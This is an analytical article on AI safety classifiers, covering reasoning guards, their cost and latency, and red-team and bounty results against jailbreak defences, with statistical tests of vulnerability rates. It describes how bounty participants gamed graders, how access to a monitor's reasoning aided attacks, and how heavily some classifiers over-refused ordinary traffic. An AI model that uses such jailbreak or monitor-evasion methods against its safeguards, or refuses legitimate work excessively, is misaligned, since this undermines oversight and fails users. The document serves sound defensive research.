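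A second round of training used difficult examples. Each guard judged an example several times, and where its verdicts disagreed, it was trained to favour the reasoning that had led to the correct one. This raised the average score, which also covers recognising refusals, by less than one point at every model size.

Once the guards could reason, size made little difference. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters raised the scores in the table by less than two points. Adding the last large collection of training data, about 27,000 examples, had a slightly larger effect, raising the score on prompts by 2.3 to 2.5 points at each size.

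These scores measure ordinary detection more than resistance to jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues cite their method's larger lead on ToxicChat as evidence that it is more robust to attacks, but ToxicChat is a collection of real user messages that includes some attacks and is mostly harmless conversation. On WildGuardTest, which also includes attacks, the largest reasoning guard scored 89.2%, compared with 88.9% for WildGuard, which is about the same size but doesn't reason.

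The written reasoning also helped find mistakes in the test labels. Three people reviewed cases where the guard's verdict differed from the label, and they read its explanation for each. After their corrections, the 8-billion-parameter guard's F1 on prompts rose from 81.1% to 89.9%. That increase is probably inflated, since the reviewers looked only at this guard's apparent errors and its explanations may have swayed them. On the same corrected labels, GPT-4o with reasoning rose from 78.0% to 81.3%.

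Reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter guard's average output from 17 to 260 tokens and its time per query from 14 to 36 milliseconds. The 1-billion-parameter guard took 27 milliseconds with reasoning, longer than the largest guard took without it. Users may wait much longer than these averages suggest. *RealGuard* (2026) reports speeds for its own guards that imply at least 340 milliseconds for the GuardReasoner models. Liu and colleagues may have measured shorter times because they processed many queries at once. RealGuard keeps the intermediate steps as numbers inside the model instead of writing them out in words. Its routine decisions take 27 to 57 milliseconds, depending on the size of the guard.

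### Reasoning on request

Asking an existing model to reason leaves its parameters and training unchanged, so it isolates the effect of reasoning better than training two guards does. Liu and colleagues tried this with general-purpose models. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's average F1 over three tasks from 73.7% to 78.6%, but GPT-4's only from 79.6% to 79.9%.

Refusals complicate this comparison. GPT-4o refused to process about 37% of the test items and GPT-4 about 25%, and the team counted every refusal as a verdict of "harmful" or "refused". The wording of the instructions may therefore have affected how often a model answered as well as how well it classified the items. General reasoning models did not do better. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 74.6% and Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter QwQ averaged 56.6%, while the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner averaged 81.8%. The team tested both general models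 on only a small sample of the items.

Some newer guards have a reasoning mode that the operator can switch on or off. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tests two of them, NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 8B, in both modes on 7,232 prompts. Only the instruction to reason differs between the modes. The firm also times each guard one request at a time, which is closer to what a single user experiences than an average over a large batch.

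This design isolates the effect of reasoning well, but it tests only part of a safety classifier's job. The guards receive prompts without answers, the prompts come from fixed public collections, and nobody adapts an attack to either mode. The main measure is F1 at each guard's own setting, which wouldn't show whether reasoning prevents an operator from choosing a strict false-positive rate. NVIDIA was a partner in the project, although Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently.

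### Reasoning from a written policy

OpenAI published two reasoning guards in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. It made them by further training general reasoning models to label content under whatever policy a developer supplies. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with the original models, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, and OpenAI's internal classifier, Safety Reasoner. In the hardest test, each model received several policies at once and scored only if it labelled the text correctly under all of them.

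| Model | Correct under all policies | F1 on OpenAI's moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

Every model in the table reasons, so something else must explain the differences in their scores. Training the models to apply policies raised the smaller model's score on the hardest test by 11.5 points and the larger model's by 13.8. The larger model has six times as many parameters, and it scored 0.4 points higher than the smaller one on that test before the training and 2.7 points higher after it. On the other two tests, the larger trained guard did no better than the smaller one. Size may have mattered little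 partly because both gpt-oss models use only a few billion of their parameters per token, so they differ less in computation than in size.

OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons directly from a policy. It recommends considering a dedicated classifier for more complex risks. Similarly, Anthropic's trained Haiku classifiers beat a larger model that reasoned from instructions. OpenAI favours reasoning when a harm is new or changing, there are too few examples to train on, small classifiers can't handle the nuances, or a good explanation matters more than speed.

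Size made a larger difference when someone tried to manipulate the models. In one of OpenAI's tests, a system message forbade the model to say a certain phrase unless a secret condition was met, and a user message tried to make it say the phrase anyway. The 120b guard resisted 72.8% of the time and the 20b guard 51.2%. The general models they came from did better, at 78.0% and 63.9%, and OpenAI doesn't yet know why the extra training made the guards easier to mislead. This test used the guards as chatbots, so it doesn't measure how often the text they review can cause a wrong verdict. But it suggests that developers shouldn't assume a reasoning guard will ignore instructions hidden in that text.

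The reasoning may also be unreliable. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), an independent test, ran the 120b guard on instructions to robots in which any harm was only implied, and the guard missed most of the harmful cases. Its scores were so close to the maximum of 1 that the researchers' threshold was within a hundred-millionth of it. Some verdicts changed from one run to the next, so the researchers took the majority verdict from three runs. These instructions were not jailbreaks, but unstable verdicts would also help an attacker who can repeat the same attempt.

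### OpenAI's two tiers

Reasoning about all content would be slow and expensive, so for topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant content. Safety Reasoner then judges that content against a detailed list of categories.

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for reaching the same judgments as human experts. Because the classifier reads the policy each time it makes a judgment, OpenAI can change the policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches a new model with a strict policy and adjusts it as it learns more about the risks.

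In some OpenAI launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computation, which adds about 19% to the computation used for everything else. Anthropic's 2026 production system adds about 1%. The figures cover different work, since OpenAI also uses Safety Reasoner to check images and videos step by step as its models generate them, but they show how much more computation a developer may be willing to use for reasoned verdicts.

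To avoid delays, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background and intervenes if it detects unsafe content. A user may then see harmful content before the check finishes, although the operator can still ban the account.

*SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard that combines both tiers in one model. In one of its three modes, the guard makes a fast judgment first and writes out its reasoning only if the case needs it. This saves the operator from running two models, but both judgments come from the same parameters. If an attack produced a confident wrong answer in the fast step, the guard would never go on to the written reasoning.

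The reasoning of such monitors can help attackers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, the safety report on a model that browses the web and carries out tasks, describes tests in which the AI Security Institute could read the monitors' reasoning and the text of the policy. The institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and repairs, which began with an earlier model and earlier safeguards. OpenAI fixed all seven. It says the extra access made weaknesses easier to find than they would be for malicious users, which is a good reason to keep a classifier's reasoning private.

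A monitor can also read the guarded model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. FAR.AI, a research organisation that spent 40 hours testing the same system, considers this more robust because the monitor can take the model's intent into account. It also warned that the system relied so heavily on this monitoring that the monitor could become a single point of failure. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI reported a figure of 84% for the monitor on one test set, and that sophisticated users may get past it more often than the test suggests.

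### Whether more reasoning brings more resistance

Much of the optimism about reasoning comes from research on models that answer users. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found that giving a reasoning model more computation for its answer usually made attacks on it less successful. Sharma and colleagues call the approach promising but note that it adds delay and may add a lot of computation. They present classifiers as a complement to it.

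The scope of the finding is disputed. Image tests in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, which also used models that answer users rather than classifiers, suggest that extra computation helps mainly against attacks close to the training data. If so, reasoning helps a model use what it has learned about attacks but can't replace that learning. The test of Haiku against Sonnet, which did use classifiers, fits this explanation.

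Reasoning can't easily supply missing facts either. OpenAI gave its two guards general-knowledge questions in 14 languages at three levels of reasoning effort, again using them as chatbots. The 20b guard's average rose from 72.2% at low effort to 75.6% at medium and 76.8% at high, still below the 120b guard's 78.1% at low effort. A small classifier that lacks the chemistry knowledge to recognise an attack may therefore gain little from reasoning for longer.

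Being good at judging harm also doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests itself, so classification results and refusal results can't replace each other. When OpenAI tested the guards as chatbots against known jailbreaks, the 20b guard was 1 to 5 points less resistant than the general model it came from, although it was much better at classification.

The theorem of Ball and colleagues gives one reason to expect reasoning to help classifiers somewhat, because a filter that takes more steps is harder to outpace. But an attacker can also exploit the extra steps by writing text that leads the classifier to conclude that the content is harmless. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to run adaptive red teaming against one trained classifier with no reasoning, short reasoning and long reasoning, all at the same false-positive rate. Repeating the test at several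 model sizes would show whether a developer gains more from a longer chain of reasoning or from a larger model.

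## What red-team results show about diminishing returns

A defence has diminishing returns if each added unit of parameters, data, compute or checks improves its robustness by less than the unit before. Howe and colleagues found one form of this in text classifiers, where doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute an attacker needed.

Whether returns diminish can depend on the measure of robustness. Suppose, hypothetically, that doubling a classifier's size always halves its attack success rate.

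| Classifier size | Attack success rate | Reduction per added unit of size | Attempts an attacker needs on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | | 6.25 |
| 2 | 8% | 8 points | 12.5 |
| 4 | 4% | 2 points | 25 |
| 8 | 2% | 0.5 points | 50 |

The returns shrink quickly when measured in percentage points. But each added unit of size requires another 6.25 attempts from the attacker, so the returns are constant by that measure. The number of attempts is usually more useful to a defender, because real attackers keep trying.

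Returns can also diminish because the remaining weaknesses are outside the classifier. Suppose that, per million attempts, 10 attacks succeed through flaws in the classifier and 2 through flaws in the surrounding software. Halving the classifier's failures lowers the total from 12 to 7, and halving them again lowers it to 4.5, but no improvement to the classifier can bring the total below 2. This limit matters in practice because Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around their classifiers could work as jailbreaks.

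To measure returns on one factor, researchers would have to red-team several versions of a classifier that differ only in that factor. The main red-team results compare whole systems instead. These results can still show whether a system that uses more compute is harder to break, if attackers succeed often enough to compare the systems meaningfully.

### The first bounty programme

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants to their bounty programme. They count 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic describes the total effort as more than 3,000 hours over two months, a cautious version of the team's central estimate of 4,720. That estimate may be too high because the team calibrated it using participants' self-reported hours.

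Anthropic paid out $95,000, but nobody found a universal jailbreak. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. When the team required matching detail, no report contained answers to more than five. Attackers can combine several jailbreaks, so the team also combined each participant's reports, and the best participant got answers to six questions by the stricter standard.

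The prototype's red-team results are good evidence that classifiers can stop universal jailbreaks for a while. They don't show that classifiers can do so without refusing too many legitimate requests, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

The results also depended on how hard the questions were. Only four reports met the half-detail standard on the hardest question, whereas more than 30 met it on the easiest. A programme with ten easy questions might have produced a universal jailbreak against the same classifiers. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered.

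Many of the best reports exploited the grading. The grader compared each answer with a list of items an unguarded model's answer would contain. Some participants reworded a harmful question as a more innocent one whose answer shared some of those items, and others got very long answers that earned marks by volume. Suppose an unguarded answer earns 8 marks, so 4 are enough for success. A long, general answer could mention four expected items without giving usable instructions.

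Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than an unguarded model's. If so, participants obtained less harmful help than the nine strongest reports suggest. But participants earned the full reward for a question once the answer reached half the detail, so they had little reason to look for a better one. The team also accepts that its grading could miss harmful answers as well as overcount them.

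None of the successful reports used well-known universal jailbreaks that leave the harmful request explicit, although these work on models without classifiers. The team concludes that attackers target the weakest part of a system, which here seems to have been the grading.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the programme's goal was a single jailbreak for all ten questions. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's later studies partly address this objection, because their main measure counts attacks that get answers to at least six of eight questions.

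### A week of public testing

Anthropic then opened a public demonstration, which The Decoder (2025) reported would run from 3 to 10 February 2025. It had eight levels, each with one question. The system withstood attacks for five days. The 339 active participants had more than 300,000 interactions with it, and four of them passed all eight levels. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a true universal jailbreak.

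The demonstration shows that a test can easily miss a rare weakness. If one interaction in 300,000 leads to a universal jailbreak, a test with 200,000 interactions has about an even chance of finding none. A programme that finds no universal jailbreak may therefore have been too short, even if it lasted for months and paid testers well.

### Four systems and 21 vulnerabilities

Cunningham and colleagues later ran bounty campaigns on all four of their systems, from the older pair of separate classifiers to the production system. The table lists each system's compute relative to the older pair and the number of high-risk vulnerabilities participants found.

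| System | Relative cost | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| First cascade | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Production system | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Taken at face value, these figures show no trade-off between compute and robustness. The production system uses about 1/29 as much compute as the older pair, and participants found vulnerabilities in it at less than a third of the rate. The first cascade has the same vulnerability rate as the exchange classifier but uses less than a fifth of the compute.

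Discovery times show a less consistent pattern. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the older pair yielded answers to all eight questions, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only such jailbreak for the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. High-risk vulnerabilities in the first cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the production system took 30.

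Cunningham and colleagues point out that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time of the four, but this comparison favours systems with few discoveries. If discovery times averaged 30 hours on every system and followed an exponential distribution, the quickest of 13 discoveries would take about 2.3 hours on average, while a single discovery would take 30. So the production system could have the longest minimum without being any harder to break. The team chose the vulnerability rate as its main measure because the other measures depend more on how much testing each system received.

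The time it takes to break a system also depends on who is attacking it. The AI Security Institute's experts broke a different system in just over seven hours, and the gap between seven hours and 100 could be due as much to their skill as to the safeguards.

### How much could be chance

The four campaigns found only 21 vulnerabilities, so chance could explain much of the difference between them. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, the number that participants find follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of finding exactly k when the expected number is λ is

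P(k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!

An exact 95% interval contains the values of λ that are reasonably compatible with the number found. At its upper end, finding k or fewer has a 2.5% chance, and at its lower end, finding k or more does. For the production system k is 1, so the upper end solves

e^(−λ) · (1 + λ) = 0.025,

which gives λ = 5.57. Dividing by 0.198 million queries gives 28.1 vulnerabilities per million. The lower end solves 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, which gives λ = 0.025, or about 0.1 per million. The same calculation for all four systems gives:

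| System | Expected number in the campaign | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 6.9 to 22.2 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.24 to 7.2 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| First cascade | 1.6 to 11.7 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production system | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

A rate of 15 per million falls inside all four intervals, so the four systems could be equally robust.

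Two intervals can overlap even when there is good evidence of a difference, so it is worth comparing the systems directly as well. Participants found 15 vulnerabilities in the older pair and the exchange classifier together, over 921,000 queries. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of those queries, or 24.5%. If the two systems were equally robust, each vulnerability would have a 24.5% chance of being in the exchange classifier. The chance that two or fewer of the 15 would be there is

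0.755^15 + 15 · 0.245 · 0.755^14 + 105 · 0.245² · 0.755^13 = 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 = 0.249.

Chance alone would therefore produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. For the production system, the total is 14 vulnerabilities over 893,000 queries, of which it received 22.2%. The chance that it would have no more than one is

0.778^14 + 14 · 0.222 · 0.778^13 = 0.030 + 0.119 = 0.149.

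The corresponding p-value for the first cascade is about 0.11. None of these comparisons is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

The result is slightly stronger when the three newer systems are combined. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair, and the same test gives a p-value of 0.045. This is weak evidence that the newer systems are more robust as a group, because the combination was chosen after seeing the results, and trying enough combinations will eventually produce a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

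The production system could also be less robust than the older pair, since the exact 95% interval for the ratio of its vulnerability rate to the older pair's runs from less than 1% to about 180%. Anthropic would need a much longer campaign to narrow that interval. If the production system had received twice as many queries and shown two vulnerabilities instead of one, the test's p-value would be almost exactly 0.05.

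These calculations probably understate the uncertainty, because vulnerabilities are unlikely to be independent. One skilled participant may find a weakness and submit several attacks based on it. If four people had found all 13 vulnerabilities in the older pair, the results would depend heavily on whether those four happened to take part.

The number of universal jailbreaks is even less conclusive. Participants found four in the older pair and none in the production system. If the two were equally vulnerable, there would still be a 37% chance of finding all four in the older pair, because it received more queries.

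The figure is 9% for the first cascade, which also had no universal jailbreaks in the bounty programme, so its result looks more like a real improvement. But expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some. A statistical test can account for luck among the participants, but not for more capable attackers who didn't take part.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one attack that got it to answer at least six of eight questions. In the first programme, nine reports contained answers to at least seven of ten questions, over an estimated 4,720 hours. At that rate, 1,736 hours would have produced about three, though the comparison is rough. Finding one or none would happen by chance about a fifth of the time, so this doesn't show that the production system is harder to break than the prototype. Doing about as well is still impressive, because the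 production system refused only 0.05% of traffic.

### What else changed between the systems

Even a clear difference in vulnerability rates would not show which change caused it, because the team changed the classifiers, the models they guarded and the rules of the programme.

| System | Guarded model | Models behind the checks | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Haiku 3.5 and a smaller model | Original eight |
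| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | Haiku 3.5 | Original eight |
| First cascade | Claude Opus 4 | Haiku 4.5 and a model a third its size | Four old, four new |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Probe on Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Four old, four new |

Before testing the first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues also gave participants sample questions with their marking criteria, which improved the quality of submissions. They raised the top reward to $35,000 and added a bonus for answers at least three quarters as detailed as an unguarded model's. These changes should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, so the results may understate the newer systems' advantage.

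Another change could have had the opposite effect, making the newer systems look more robust than they are. The team raised rewards for universal jailbreaks and lowered them for attacks that answered fewer questions. An attack that answers six questions still counts as a high-risk vulnerability, but participants had less reason to develop or submit one.

The query counts also depend on the classifier, because the team included only queries from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused. They meant this rule to exclude people who had joined the programme for free access to the model. Suppose a participant sends 10,000 harmless-looking attacks. If one system refuses 4% of them and another refuses 6%, all 10,000 count towards the second system's total and none towards the first's. The second system would then have a lower vulnerability rate even if participants found the same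 number of vulnerabilities in both.

For the first cascade and the production system, Anthropic gave participants free access to a special version of the model instead of usage credits. It expected this to reduce misuse of the programme, so the filter may have removed a different share of queries in the later campaigns. The published counts don't show how much this affected the rates.

The compute used by the safeguards fell nearly thirtyfold with no measured loss of robustness, which matters to a company that has to check every exchange. More parameters might still have improved robustness. To test that, Anthropic would have to replace the Haiku classifier in the production system with larger and smaller ones and run equally long red-team campaigns on each.

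### The cost of breaking whole systems

Independent testers have found much larger differences between companies than those between Anthropic's four systems. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models for FAR.AI in June and July 2026. They assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological or nuclear threats, explosive threats, and cyberattacks.

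| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower bounds from FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The announcement describes the leaderboard as a floor and says that finding no universal jailbreak in the test does not certify a model as secure.

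The effort an attack takes also depends on the attacker's skill. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks and 77% of those the expert chose were universal jailbreaks. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The two methods had high success rates in the same domains, so the expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had already found.

None of the 1,000 random attacks worked, which shows, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks would. The building blocks allow more than 100 million valid combinations, so up to 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks. All 500 expert-chosen attacks also failed, which makes such a large number less likely but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

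The automated grader may also have missed some universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 attempts and found that it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would be recorded as working on about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Anthropic's first bounty programme had the opposite problem, because participants could earn marks for answers of little real use.

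All the attacks were static, though some included a fixed follow-up message. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, but note that these can work especially well against the most robust systems. The leaderboard is therefore better at identifying weak safeguards than at measuring strong ones. Cunningham and colleagues advise developers to keep using human red-teamers because a defence can overfit to synthetic tests.

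Gray Swan (2026), which tests AI systems with the help of more than 23,000 red-teamers, launched a broader public tracker in December 2026. Its results showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays a TechCrunch report. This is another reason to measure how robustness changes with the attacker's effort instead of relying on one success rate.

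None of these comparisons isolates the design or size of a classifier. FAR.AI sent its attacks to the companies' ordinary services, where each model's training and all its surrounding safeguards work together. A model can also become harder to break by refusing more requests. Anthropic had given Fable 5's classifiers an unusually large safety margin, so some of the model's resistance may come from blocking more harmless requests, which the cost of finding a jailbreak doesn't measure.

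The results suggest that some companies could still gain a lot from known defences. A company whose model costs $58 to break is probably far from the point of diminishing returns. Timm and colleagues recommend separate filters for prompts and answers, along with monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal signals, and say that several developers already use such methods.

Progress can also be limited to one kind of harm. The expert-chosen attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. This pattern fits better with safeguards aimed at biology than with more capable models simply being harder to break.

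### Rating jailbreaks by severity

Counting vulnerabilities gives the same weight to a jailbreak that anyone can use and one that takes an expert a month. Developers and outside testers also disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which Gleave co-wrote, says that companies listen to reports from FAR.AI, which he leads, but dispute how serious the jailbreaks are and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

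In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft framework for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores four components from 0 to 3, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Abilities close to those of a model without safeguards |
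| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a skilled person to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain counts most. Business Standard reports that the Forum will test this first version on different jailbreaks and has asked for comments by 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the framework before then.

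A better classifier could lower several of these scores without stopping every jailbreak. If finding a jailbreak used to take an hour with public tools and now takes a month with special equipment, the score for ease of discovery falls even if the number of jailbreaks stays the same.

However, a jailbreak's score for capability gain can change over time, because the scale compares it with what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's draft scale from July 2026 works the same way. Its examples include a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before any other tool could find the flaw, but today it would score zero because every security scanner detects it.

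This makes sense for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but it makes classifiers harder to compare. A developer could replace its classifier with a larger one and see severity ratings fall the next year only because other tools had improved. To learn whether the larger classifier helped, the developer would have to rate jailbreaks of both classifiers against the same baseline.
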